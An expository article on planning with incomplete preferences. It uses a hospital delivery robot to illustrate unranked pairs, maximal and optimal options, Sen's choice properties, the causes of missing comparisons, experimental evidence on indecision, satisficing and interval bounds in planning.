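# Planning with incomplete preferences: unfinished comparison, unknown preferences and incomparable outcomes

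## Preference relations that leave pairs unranked

Planning is choosing actions in advance based on their possible outcomes. A planner, whether a person or a program, needs a model of what its actions do and some account of which outcomes its user prefers. Decision theory usually assumes that these preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the user either prefers one or finds them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people often do not have complete preferences and often do not need them. For example, someone who must pick one of five objects, and knows that she likes one of them better than each of the rest, does not need to rank the other four.

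Preferences are incomplete when they leave at least one pair of outcomes unranked. A ranking may be missing because the choice had to be made before anyone had finished comparing the outcomes, because the planner does not know what its user prefers, or because neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good. The mathematics is the same in every case. A missing ranking starts to matter when both outcomes are serious candidates. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) observed that earlier work on planning for goals that unfold over time had assumed that every pair of outcomes was comparable, and they dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*.

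### A robot with charge for one trip

A hospital delivery robot has enough charge for a single trip. It can take a sample to the laboratory (L), take medicine to a ward (M), take both the medicine and the post to the ward (M+), or deliver nothing (N). Its user prefers M+ to M, because the post is a small extra, and prefers both M and L to N. The user does not rank L against either M or M+.

Planners commonly describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the robot, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A state might record the robot's location, what it carries and its remaining charge, and the probabilities might account for a corridor that is sometimes blocked. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or after each history of states. Because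 the next state depends partly on chance, a policy generally determines the probability of each course of events rather than a single outcome. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) spells this out for tasks that end. Suppose for now that the corridors are clear and every trip succeeds. Choosing a policy then amounts to choosing L, M, M+ or N, and the only remaining difficulty is ranking them.

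### Weak preference and what it defines

The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as good as B. The other relations between two outcomes follow from whether A ≽ B holds and whether B ≽ A holds, which gives four possible cases.

| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | Relation | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A, written A ≻ B | M+ ≻ M, M ≻ N, M+ ≻ N, L ≻ N |
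| no | yes | strict preference for B, written B ≻ A | the same four pairs, read from the other side |
| yes | yes | indifference (a tie), written A ∼ B | only each outcome with itself |
| no | no | unranked pair | L and M; L and M+ |

We can infer that M+ is better than N by transitivity (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C), although the user never stated it. A relation that is transitive and reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) is a preorder. A preorder in which no two different outcomes tie is a partial order, and the robot's preferences are one. A preorder is also complete if, for every pair of outcomes, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. The robot's preferences are not complete, because the user ranks only four of the six pairs that the four deliveries form.

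Planning research has adopted these definitions with little change. The preference model in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* is a countable set of outcomes with a preorder on it. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) applies the same scheme to goals such as "eventually reach region A", and calls two goals "incomparable" when neither is weakly preferred to the other. This usage covers every pair without a recorded preference, whatever the reason. In philosophy, "incomparable" usually has the stronger meaning that no ranking exists, so "unranked" is the safer term for the formal relation.

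### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

The user favours neither L nor M, but the two are not equally good. If they were, M+ would be at least as good as L, because M+ is at least as good as M and M would be at least as good as L. L could not also be at least as good as M+, because M ≽ L and L ≽ M+ would give M ≽ M+, which contradicts the user's strict preference for M+ over M. M+ would therefore be strictly better than L, but the user has no ranking between them. Similar reasoning rules out a tie between L and M+, since it would make L strictly better than M.

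Informally, outcomes that tie are interchangeable in every comparison, so any improvement to one, however slight, should make it better than the other. Adding the post to the medicine does not do this. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with the same structure: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. The larger sum is better than the smaller, but someone may still decline to rank either against the life. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and disagree about how much it proves about value. For a preorder, however, the definitions alone imply that L and M do not tie.

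It does assume that indifference is transitive, though, and there are well-known cases against that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells one with 1,000 cups of coffee, each holding one grain of sugar more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so each cup seems as good as the next, but the first cup is clearly better than the last for someone who dislikes sugar. One could try to read the robot's case in the same way, as a complete ranking that ignores small differences. If M+ scores 1.5, L 0.75, M 0 and N −2, and only a difference greater than 1 counts as a preference, all six comparisons match the user's, with "too close to call" where the table has "unranked".

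The structure of these four outcomes does not by itself decide between the two readings, but a further improvement would. Suppose the robot could also bring the ward a clean blanket along with the medicine and the post, and that the user preferred this to M+ but still did not rank it against L. Its score would have to exceed that of M+ by more than 1, and therefore that of M by more than 2, so no score for L could be within 1 of both the new outcome's score and M's. The user can also easily tell a sample from a box of medicine, whereas the coffee drinker cannot tell neighbouring cups apart.

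### Maximal and optimal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available option, and maximal if no available option is strictly better. When all four deliveries are available to the robot, N is not maximal because the other three are better, and M is not maximal because M+ is better. No available option is better than L or M+, so the maximal set is {L, M+}. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. A planner instructed to "take the best option" therefore has no option to take, but one instructed to "take an option that nothing beats" can take either L or M+.

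Maximal options exist under much weaker conditions than optimal ones. Any nonempty finite set of options has a maximal option if the strict preferences contain no cycles, even if some pairs are unranked. Someone who starts at any option and keeps moving to a strictly better one can never return to an earlier option, so they must eventually reach one with no strictly better alternative, which is maximal.

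Gray sets out several results by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen on how optimal and maximal options are related. Every optimal option is maximal. A maximal option may not be optimal, but in a preorder this happens only when no option is optimal. If O is optimal and X is maximal, then O is at least as good as X but not strictly better, because X is maximal. X is therefore at least as good as O and, by transitivity, at least as good as everything else, so X is also optimal. Without transitivity, the two sets can differ even when an optimal option exists. In Gray's example, a ties with b, b ties with c, and a and c are unranked, so all three are maximal but only b is optimal. Transitivity would require a and c to tie.

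An unranked pair need not affect a planner's choice. If the robot had enough charge for both errands, and the user preferred having both done to having either one done alone, the combined trip would be optimal even with L and M+ unranked.

Sen also showed that one can always rewrite maximising as optimising by counting every unranked pair as a tie. In the robot's case, L then ties with both M and M+, and the options that are "at least as good as all others" are L and M+, as they should be. But ties are then not transitive, since M+ is strictly better than M. This method gives the right options for any one menu, but it doesn't help a planner whose later calculations assume that ties are transitive.

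### The trace in choice

Economists often have to infer preferences from choices, which raises the question of whether an unranked pair would show up in choices at all. An option is choosable from a menu if the chooser has not ruled it out. For a chooser who takes maximal options, both deliveries are choosable from the menu {L, M}. When M+ is added to the menu, M is no longer choosable, but L still is, along with M+.

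This violates a condition that Sen named property beta. If two options are both choosable from a smaller menu, beta requires that in any larger menu containing them either both are choosable or neither is. The idea is that two options with equal claims to be chosen should compare the same way with any added option. Beta holds for anyone who picks the best options from a complete and transitive ranking, so its failure is evidence that the chooser has no such ranking. A companion condition, property alpha, still holds. It requires that an option choosable from a larger menu remain choosable from any smaller menu that contains it, and an option that nothing in the larger menu beats is also unbeaten in the smaller one.

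Beta fails only when some available option is better than one member of the unranked pair and not better than the other. If the robot cannot carry post, L and M are both choosable from {L, M}, and adding N does not change this. Beta then holds, and the choices are exactly those of a user for whom L and M tie.

Alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to infer preferences from choices. In Gray's wording, if a chooser leaves y out while x is choosable from the same menu, then she prefers x to y. In the menu {L, M, M+}, L is choosable and M is not, so the axiom implies that the user strictly prefers L to M. The user has no such preference, because M is unchoosable only due to the presence of M+.

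Gray concludes that the choices of someone who maximises cannot reveal her preferences. That seems right about single choices, and about any method that assumes the weak axiom. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, makes the narrower point that choosing x from {x, y} reveals a weak preference for x only if preferences are assumed to be complete, because someone who has to take one of two unranked options will still take one. But Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, relaxed the weak axiom and showed that choice behaviour may then distinguish an indifferent agent from an undecided one. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies their method to data in which the same person chooses differently on different occasions.

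A practical obstacle is that beta concerns everything a person would be willing to choose, while a shopper or a nurse normally takes one thing. To address this, Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects tick as many items as they liked on each of 50 menus, drawn from six bundles of gift cards. At the end, the experimenter picked one menu at random for payment. Subjects who had ticked everything on it received a random item from it. The others made a final choice, and lost part of their cash if they chose an item they had not ticked before. For 100 of the subjects, discarding at most 15 of the 50 choices made the rest consistent with a complete ranking, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking.

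So complete preferences with ties described most of these people fairly well, in a setting where the goods were familiar and worth the same amount. This is weaker evidence against gaps in their preferences than it may seem. Someone may tick two bundles because they seem equally good or because she cannot rank them, and it takes a comparison across menus to distinguish these cases. The allowance of 15 discarded choices is also large enough that a gap in someone's preferences could be mistaken for a few errors.

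### One utility function and many completions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that A gets a higher number than B exactly when A is strictly preferred, and the same number exactly when the two are ranked equally. No such function fits the robot's user. Whatever numbers L and M get, one is larger or they are equal, which would mean that the user prefers L, prefers M, or ranks them equally, and all three are false. For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive.

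One can ask for less, namely that the function give the higher number whenever there is a strict preference, with no promise in the other direction. The numbers 0 for N, 1 for M, 1.5 for L and 2 for M+ satisfy this. They respect everything the user said, but nobody could recover the user's preferences from them, because the 1.5 looks just like a judgement that the sample falls between the medicine alone and the medicine with post. (A set of several utility functions, which counts an option as preferred only where all of them agree, avoids the problem.)

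Those numbers represent a completion, which is a ranking of all pairs that keeps every comparison already made, so that strict preferences stay strict and ties stay ties. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a total order, and the corresponding result holds for preorders, so a completion always exists. It is unique only if the original preferences rank every pair, because for any unranked pair, one completion puts the first option higher and another puts the second higher. The robot's preferences have five completions.

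| Completion | Best from {L, M} | Best from {L, M, M+, N} |
|---|---|---|
| L ≻ M+ ≻ M ≻ N | L | L |
| L ∼ M+ ≻ M ≻ N | L | L, M+ |
| M+ ≻ L ≻ M ≻ N | L | M+ |
| M+ ≻ L ∼ M ≻ N | L, M | M+ |
| M+ ≻ M ≻ L ≻ N | M | M+ |

An option that is best under a completion is also maximal under the original preferences, because a completion never removes a strict preference. A planner that picks one of these rankings and optimises will therefore never send the robot out with the medicine but not the post when it could have taken both. But the user's actual preferences allow either L or M from the short menu and either L or M+ from the long one, and no row allows all of these choices. Each row rules out at least one of them by ranking the sample against the medicine, a comparison the user never made.

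## Three reasons why a comparison is missing

Whether a planner should try to supply a missing comparison depends on why it is missing. Decision theorists spent a long time on whether to allow such gaps at all. In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can say neither which of two things he prefers nor that he wants them equally. Ten years later Leonard Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness and, as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts, settled on the relation "is not preferred to". In both a tie and an unranked pair, neither option is preferred to the other, so the theory didn't need to distinguish them. Robert Aumann questioned completeness in 1962 because he found it hard to accept even as a norm for rational people.

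### Sen's inescapability, and what planners made of it

In 1997 Sen used the term "decisional inescapability" to describe how a person may have to choose whether or not she has finished ranking the options. He traced incomplete rankings to limited information and unresolved value conflicts. Inescapability is why gaps in a ranking matter, whatever their cause, rather than another cause of them.

Kulkarni and Fu (2022) apply Sen's term "inescapability" to robots in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives*. They give two reasons why preferences in control applications may have to be incomplete. The first is inescapability, which means that an agent must decide within a time limit and with incomplete information about the user's preferences, for example because it has lost contact with a server. This turns Sen's condition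 on choice into a cause of incomplete preferences. The second reason is "incommensurability", which means that the outcomes lack any standard basis for comparison, as with the quality of an apple and that of a banana. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) stays closer to Sen and describes decisions that players must make even when they cannot rank some outcomes.

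The two shortages need different remedies, although it is understandable that Kulkarni and Fu joined them, since a robot with unlimited time could wait for the connection to return. Suppose the hospital robot has stored hundreds of its user's past rulings and could infer from them a ranking of the sample (L) against the medicine (M) in a minute, but the lift doors close in ten seconds. More computation would fill this gap, while calling the user would only use up the ten seconds. Now suppose the robot has the whole afternoon but knows only the preferences that its user first gave it. Only the user can then supply the missing comparison, because no amount of inference will eliminate any of the five completions of those preferences.

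It is useful to reserve "inescapability" for missing comparisons that result from limited time and memory, and "incomplete information" for the planner's ignorance of its user's preferences. "Incomparable" can then keep its stronger meaning, for outcomes between which no ranking exists.

The reason a comparison is missing can depend on whether we consider the user's limits or the planner's. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, attribute incompleteness to the difficulty of specifying comparisons between all possible subsets of goals. One course of events can satisfy several goals, so ten goals give 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs. A user who could rank any pair in five seconds would need about a month without sleep to rank them all. She lacks the time to finish, while the planner lacks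 information about her preferences, and a few well-chosen questions may be enough for it to plan.

A comparison can also be missing because the person doesn't know the relevant facts. *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations* (2014) treats lack of information as a natural source of incompleteness. It assumes that a person can decide between any two situations if she has enough information, which may have to be extremely precise. The robot's user might want the medicine to go first if the patient on the ward is awake and the sample to go first if he is asleep. Until somebody checks on the patient, neither computing nor asking her will settle which should go first. Sen's "limited information" covers this case, but Kulkarni and Fu's wording does not. A planner can often handle it by describing the outcomes in more detail, because the user can rank L against M once the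 description includes whether the patient is awake.

### Whether and how a gap can close

Sen also distinguished gaps by the person's attitude to them. Incompleteness is tentative when someone has not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more thought or information. It is assertive when she maintains that the pair cannot be ranked. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sort gaps by how many ways there are to resolve them. A gap may be resolvable in exactly one way, usually because a complete ranking exists and the person has yet to discover it by observation, introspection or inference. It may be resolvable in several ways, with the result undetermined until she arrives at one. Or it may be irresolvable. Their examples of irresolvable gaps include comparing the death of a friend with the deaths of two acquaintances, and the destruction of the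 pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

These schemes overlap a good deal.

| Why the ranking is missing | Sen | Kulkarni and Fu | Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice fell due before anyone finished comparing | tentative | inescapability | resolvable, usually in one way | more computation or thought |
| The planner does not know what its user prefers | tentative, from the planner's side | inescapability | resolvable in one way, if the user has a preference | the user's answer |
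| Neither outcome is better and they are not equally good | assertive, if the chooser recognises it | incommensurability | irresolvable | nothing |

Gaps that can be resolved in several ways have no row of their own, though they are probably common. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that people's preferences are unstable over even very short periods, and that this is not just random noise around a complete ranking, because preferences also change systematically with how the options are presented. For example, the robot's user might pick the sample when the screen shows that the laboratory closes at five, and the medicine when it shows that the ward has waited since three, although she knew both facts all along. The robot can act on her answer, but she had no earlier ranking to report, and the wording of the question helped to determine her choice. Until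 she settles the matter, the gap is like incomparability, because there is no ranking to find. Once she has settled it and stands by the result, the planner has an ordinary preference to follow.

Assertive gaps also differ from irresolvable ones, because Sen's term "assertive" describes what a person maintains, and she can be wrong. A user who declares after a minute's thought that nobody could rank L against M may rank them easily a week later. A user may also make the opposite mistake and keep searching for a ranking that does not exist.

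Kulkarni and Fu use "incommensurable" for outcomes that are "fundamentally incomparable". The Stanford entry defines it more narrowly, as describing two alternatives that cannot be measured in the same unit. Irresolvable gaps are often cases of incommensurability too, but alternatives without a shared unit can still be ranked. For example, apples and bananas may have no common scale of quality, but most people still know which they want.

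### What the notation leaves out

A preference relation doesn't record why a comparison is missing. In Kulkarni and Fu's companion paper, *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid has to visit at least one of the regions A, B and E. Its instructions rank B and E above A but don't compare B with E. Kulkarni and Fu sort pairs of goals into a set P of strict preferences and a set J of "incomparable" pairs. They put B and E in J, and explain in the accompanying text that the two are incomparable "due to incompletely known preferences". The paper's introduction gives another example of incomparable outcomes, the trolley problem, where the choice is between sacrificing passengers and sacrificing pedestrians. That pair would go into J as well.

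This does no harm while the robot computes a plan, because in both cases it has no ranking to use. It becomes a problem when someone wants to improve the plan, because one question to the user might remove the pair B and E from J, while a quick answer in the trolley case may be worth very little. Someone who had only P and J could not tell which pairs were worth asking about. Labelling each unranked pair with the reason it is unranked would be enough to prevent this.

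Some comparisons are missing because of how the preferences are modelled. The cleaning-robot paper compares paths by the most preferred goals each achieves. By its definition, a path that visits B and E is incomparable to one that visits only B, because neither path achieves a goal strictly preferred to any goal the other achieves, and the two sets of goals are not identical. Most people who wanted both regions clean would prefer the first path. More computing would not make the paths comparable, and the user may never have doubted which was better. The remedy is to add "visit both B and E" as a goal ranked above B, or to change the rule for comparing paths.

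### Finding the reason for a gap

A gap that cannot affect the decision needs no diagnosis. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which evaluates how language models reason about unsettled preferences, makes the point that an acceptable action can remain available even when preferences are not fully specified. When the gap does matter, three questions help to locate its source:

- Would the planner reach a ranking if it went on computing with what it already has? If so, the gap is due to inescapability.
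- Would the user's answer settle it? If she already has a preference, the gap is due to incomplete information.
- Suppose the user knows the relevant facts, has had time to think, and still cannot rank the two. Does a small improvement to one of them leave her just as unable to rank them? If so, the outcomes may be incomparable.

The answer to the first question is no for L against M as the robot first received them, because the stated preferences imply nothing about how the sample compares with the medicine. The robot should therefore ask the user if it can. If she answers "the medicine", that also settles L against M+, because M+ is better than M. If she answers "the sample", L against M+ remains open, which is the comparison that matters when the robot can also carry the post. If she has thought about it and says that she cannot rank L against M, and that adding the post makes no difference,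 the evidence points to incomparable outcomes.

The question about a small improvement has to come last, once the user has finished comparing and knows every relevant fact. L is unranked against both M and M+, which rules out a tie but doesn't explain why the ranking is missing. The user may prefer the sample to the medicine, with or without the post, and not have told the robot. If she has finished comparing, knows the relevant facts and still can't rank the pair, that is evidence that the outcomes are incomparable, but not proof, since she might manage to rank them tomorrow.

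More than one of these reasons can also apply to a single pair. Suppose that whichever errand the robot leaves undone must wait for the next robot, and that the user has said the sample should go first if the ward would wait less than ten minutes. The robot has the timetable but needs a minute to work out the wait. If the answer is five minutes, computing has settled the comparison. If it is an hour, the user's rule does not apply and the robot has to ask her. She may have a firm view about long waits that she never thought to mention, or she may find that she cannot weigh one patient's hour of pain against another's later diagnosis, and that the post does not change this. Before the robot computes the wait, its records look the same in all of these cases. In a case like this, it makes sense to start with whatever is easiest to check.

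### Experiments on indecision and indifference

People sometimes say "I don't mind" when they mean "I don't know", which raises the question of whether gaps in human preferences are real, and of which kind. Several experiments try to distinguish indecision from indifference. All of them ask subjects about their own preferences, so they cannot find in a subject the kind of gap that arises when a planner does not know its user's preferences. In these experiments, the experimenter has the incomplete information about the subject's preferences.

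Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, asked subjects to choose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and let them postpone the decision to a later session at a small cost. Someone who finds two options equally good has no reason to pay for a delay, but someone who expects to be surer of her preference later does. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and that risk aversion remained after allowing for this. An earlier study, *Are preferences incomplete?*, had tested for incompleteness using choices among menus of lotteries.

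Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion depends on assuming a link between incompleteness and a taste for flexibility. The objection seems right, and it affects which gaps the design can find. A person with complete preferences may pay to keep her options open in case her mood changes, while someone who regards two options as incomparable may not pay if she expects nothing from waiting. Paying for delay is therefore best suited to detecting inescapability, or gaps that the subject expects new facts to close.

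Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) also let some subjects defer at a small cost, this time with real goods, while others had to choose. Subjects who were free to defer made more consistent choices overall. This suggests that forcing people to choose creates some of the inconsistency economists observe, though a subject may defer because thinking is tiring as well as because she sees no ranking. Gerasimou later extended the forced-choice part of this design in his gift-card experiment, where subjects could tick several items. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that uses deferral within lists of choices to find the range over which someone is unsure, so that several utility functions could represent her preferences.

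Cettolin and Riedl let subjects hand over the choice. Fifty-five participants in Maastricht each faced 21 decisions between two urns of 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the subject's chosen colour won €15. The first urn had a known composition, with five fewer winning balls in each successive decision, and the second had an unknown composition that stayed the same. In every decision a subject could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for her. Someone who values the unknown urn like a known one with, say, 42 winning balls should switch from the known urn to the unknown one once, and can be truly indifferent in at most one decision.

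Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 participants who had made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list, but report similar results with everyone included. Of the remaining 35, 48% ticked the indifference option at least twice. In a control experiment with 50 new participants, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of the 40 kept in the analysis ticked the option once or never. Carelessness about small differences is therefore unlikely to explain the repeated ticking. In a third experiment, they raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. If participants had a range of probabilities in mind for that urn, the stretch of decisions on which they were undecided should move towards known urns with better odds. It did, with significant increases in ticking where the known urn offered a 55% or 60% chance of winning.

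These gaps come from ignorance of the facts. Anyone who had counted the balls in the second urn could have ranked the two urns at once, and the prizes were all in money, so there was no conflict of values. But they may not be gaps. A subject with complete preferences may prefer the coin toss to either urn because it spreads her exposure to the unknown one. The journal version, Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), therefore makes the more careful claim that the choices of about half the participants conflict with models that assume both complete preferences and "certainty independence". This is roughly the condition that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome does not change their ranking. The journal version also adds an experiment to distinguish incomplete preferences from complete ones that violate this condition.

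In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they did not know which gamble they preferred. Their main sample was 639 Americans recruited online. The gambles' payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. In one treatment, each subject made 50 comparisons and could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, the experimenters told them that they would estimate each subject's preferences from her answers, leaving out any comparison marked "don't know". They would then use the estimate to make a choice for her that she had not seen, and pay her accordingly. This put the experimenters in much the same position as a planner whose user is absent.

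In this treatment, 39% of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, though only in about 3% of all comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between that answer and a tie, since 93% ranked the two the same when comparing a gamble with itself, and fewer than 1% said they did not know. The gambles that drew a "don't know" also differed more in their payoffs than the ones subjects called equal, which fits the idea that large trade-offs are harder than small ones. "Don't know" answers took longer, at 10.5 seconds on average against 8.8 for strict preferences, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

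Nielsen and Rigotti then looked for the cause. A subject might be unsure how likely a verb is, or unsure how much risk she wants to take. Information about past words would reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Of the subjects who were uncertain of their probability estimate, 43% gave at least one "don't know", compared with 36% of those who were certain. When about 300 new subjects received the same gambles with the odds stated, 37% still did so. This points towards unclear tastes, but it fits poorly with Cettolin and Riedl's control experiment, in which the repeated indifference nearly vanished once the odds were known. The measures differ, since Nielsen and Rigotti count a single "don't know" in 50 comparisons, while Cettolin and Riedl count only repeated use of an option in an orderly list. Nielsen and Rigotti's samples are much larger, so their result probably deserves more weight,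 at least for gambles like theirs.

Another treatment, with 200 new subjects, comes closer to separating the sources. The experimenters replaced some payoffs with the symbols x and y, and told subjects only that each stood for an amount between $0 and $20. Nearly all subjects (94%) had a strict preference between a gamble paying $14 or x and one paying $8 or x, as they should, because x is the same in both. But 36% said they did not know when the gambles paid $14 or x and $14 or y. That share rose to about half when formulas in x and y replaced the symbols.

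In one of these harder comparisons, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, the first paid 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) and the second paid 8 − y + 3x − 6. Subtracting shows that the first pays more unless y is greater than 2x + 2, which would happen only about one time in five if both amounts were equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Someone who answered "don't know" may have lacked the values of x and y, the patience for the algebra, or both. So the treatment shows that missing facts and unfinished computation can both lead to "don't know", and that we can't tell from the answer alone which was the cause.

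The same problem limits the main result. After the experiment, 75% of those who had answered "don't know" said they were unsure of their own preference, and 17% said they did not see how to make the comparison. The first reason may not indicate a preference not yet found, nor the second incomparability, because people were choosing from a short list after about half an hour of similar questions. A study that aims to separate inescapability from incomparable outcomes should give the same people much longer with the same pairs, and then offer small improvements to the pairs they still could not rank.

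Nielsen and Rigotti also had the 639 subjects make the same comparisons without the options "the same" and "don't know". Subjects reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available. About 95% of subjects reversed at least one, and Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these people had gaps in their preferences that they were unaware of. The 95% figure is weak evidence by itself, because if people slipped on 6% of 45 comparisons, independently each time, about 94% would reverse at least one. The better evidence is that reversals were most frequent on the comparisons where other subjects most often said they did not know. Uniform slips would not explain this pattern, but people may slip more often when a comparison is close.

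*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) presents choice data that violate both completeness and transitivity, while most theories of choice under uncertainty relax only one of the two. An experimenter who assumes transitivity and treats every inconsistency as evidence of a missing preference may therefore misclassify some cyclic preferences as missing.

Money lotteries can reveal little about outcomes that might be incomparable, such as a sample and a box of medicine, because every payoff is already on one scale. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) offers more relevant evidence. Its interviews, together with earlier studies in which participants volunteered that they felt torn, support the view that people experience indecision in pairwise comparisons and can report it. The paper also distinguishes conflict from indifference, and considers whether letting people report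 either one would help a system learn their underlying views faster. Someone who feels torn may only need more time, so a report of conflict does not establish that no ranking exists, but a planner would be wrong to record it as a tie.

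## Choosing when time or memory runs out

The lift doors close in ten seconds, and the hospital robot has not finished comparing the sample (L) with the medicine and post (M+). Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, observes that the natural advice to find more information or reflect further evades the question at such a moment, because the chooser needs to know what to choose in her present position.

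Sen advises taking a maximal option. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. One stack was very likely larger or tastier, so a best option probably existed, but the donkey did not need to identify it, since either stack was better than starving. Similarly, if the robot misses the lift, it delivers nothing (N), which it already knows is worse than both L and M+.

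The argument works because not choosing also has an outcome, often a bad one. Someone who holds out for the best option may end up with one she always knew was worse than others. The advice is the same whether or not the missing ranking could ever be filled in, so the robot can act without first finding out why the ranking is missing.

Sen suggests dropping the assumption, common in information theory, that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. Under that assumption, gaps in a ranking due to unfinished thinking could not exist. A robot with a map, a timetable and a record of its user's rulings would already know every ranking they imply.

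The rule guarantees little early on. A planner that has compared nothing has found no option better than any other, so every option counts as maximal, including N. The set of maximal options shrinks as the planner makes more comparisons. Choosing a maximal option ensures that the robot does not pick something it knows to be worse than an available alternative, but its choice may still be far worse than the best option.

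### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a different rule in 1955. According to Tyson's *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005), Simon thought that limits on information and computation prevent people from making optimal decisions, and that they "satisfice" instead, taking an option that meets some criterion, whether or not it is the best. In Tyson's notation, an option x is acceptable from a menu A if f(x) ≥ θ(A), where f(x) is the utility of x and θ(A) is the threshold for that menu. The threshold can be no higher than the highest utility on the menu, and when the two are equal, satisficing is the same as ordinary maximising.

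Satisficing sets a minimum standard for the robot's choice, which Sen's rule does not, and it lets the robot stop without looking at every option. However, the robot may choose something that is not maximal. If it accepts the first delivery worth at least 6 and evaluates the medicine alone (M) first, it may leave the post behind, even though a quick comparison would have shown that M+ was better. The threshold can also be higher than the utility of every available option. Tyson's definition excludes this by capping the threshold at the highest available utility, but a planner that has not finished evaluating its options does not know what that utility is.

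Tyson also shows that the two rules are more similar than they look. In his model, the chooser has a complete ranking but perceives only part of it, and she may perceive less when the menu is longer. If she notices a preference between two options in a long menu, she also notices it in a shorter menu that contains both. She chooses an option that is maximal under the preferences she has noticed. If those preferences are orderly enough, her choices are exactly those of a satisficer whose threshold varies with the menu.

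Such a chooser can violate property alpha, the condition that an option choosable from a larger menu stays choosable from any smaller menu that contains it. In Tyson's example, the options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the chooser notices only that w is worse than the others, and accepts x, y or z. When w is removed, she notices that z is better than x and y, and accepts only z. This violates alpha because x is no longer choosable from the smaller menu.

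Checking for violations of alpha can help tell the sources of a gap apart. Maximal choice from fixed incomplete preferences always satisfies alpha, so a violation is some evidence that the chooser had not finished comparing. It is not conclusive, because a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake also violates alpha. And someone who has not finished comparing may still satisfy alpha if they get more time for longer menus.

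### Bounds that have not yet separated

A program often represents an unfinished comparison as a lower and an upper bound on each option's value. Value iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, repeatedly re-estimates each state's value as the value of its best action. An action's value is the average of the old estimates for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a version that keeps two estimates per state, one starting too low and the other too high (0 and 1 if the value is the probability of reaching a goal). The true value lies between them after every round, so the planner can stop at any time and still have a correct interval.

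For example, suppose a door on one route to the laboratory opens for the robot half the time, jams permanently one time in ten, and otherwise lets it try again. The probability p of getting through satisfies p = 0.5 + 0.4p. Starting from [0, 1], successive rounds give the bounds [0.5, 0.9], [0.7, 0.86] and [0.78, 0.844], which approach the true value of about 0.833. If another route succeeds with probability 0.75, the robot needs three rounds to rank the two routes, because 0.75 lies within the second pair of bounds but below the third.

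The robot can compare its deliveries in the same way, counting one as better than another only when its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Suppose the robot has these bounds when it has to choose.

| Delivery | Bounds on its value | Most the robot could lose by taking it |
|---|---|---|
| L | [5, 11] | 3.5, if M+ is worth 8.5 and L only 5 |
| M+ | [7.5, 8.5] | 3.5, if L is worth 11 and M+ only 7.5 |
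| M | [6, 7] | 5, if L is worth 11 and M only 6 |
| N | [0, 1] | 11, if L is worth 11 and N nothing |

M+ is better than M because 7.5 is greater than 7, and all three deliveries are better than N. L is unranked against M and M+ because its interval overlaps theirs. The preferences the user first gave the robot had the same rankings and gaps, but here each delivery has one exact value, and the gaps exist only because the robot has not finished computing. Adding the post does not settle the comparison with L, because the improvement is small compared with the robot's uncertainty about L.

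Sen's rule permits L or M+, and the most the robot could lose is the same for both. A satisficer with a threshold of 6 could take M or M+. With a threshold of 9, it would have to keep computing, because only L could reach 9 and its lower bound is still 5.

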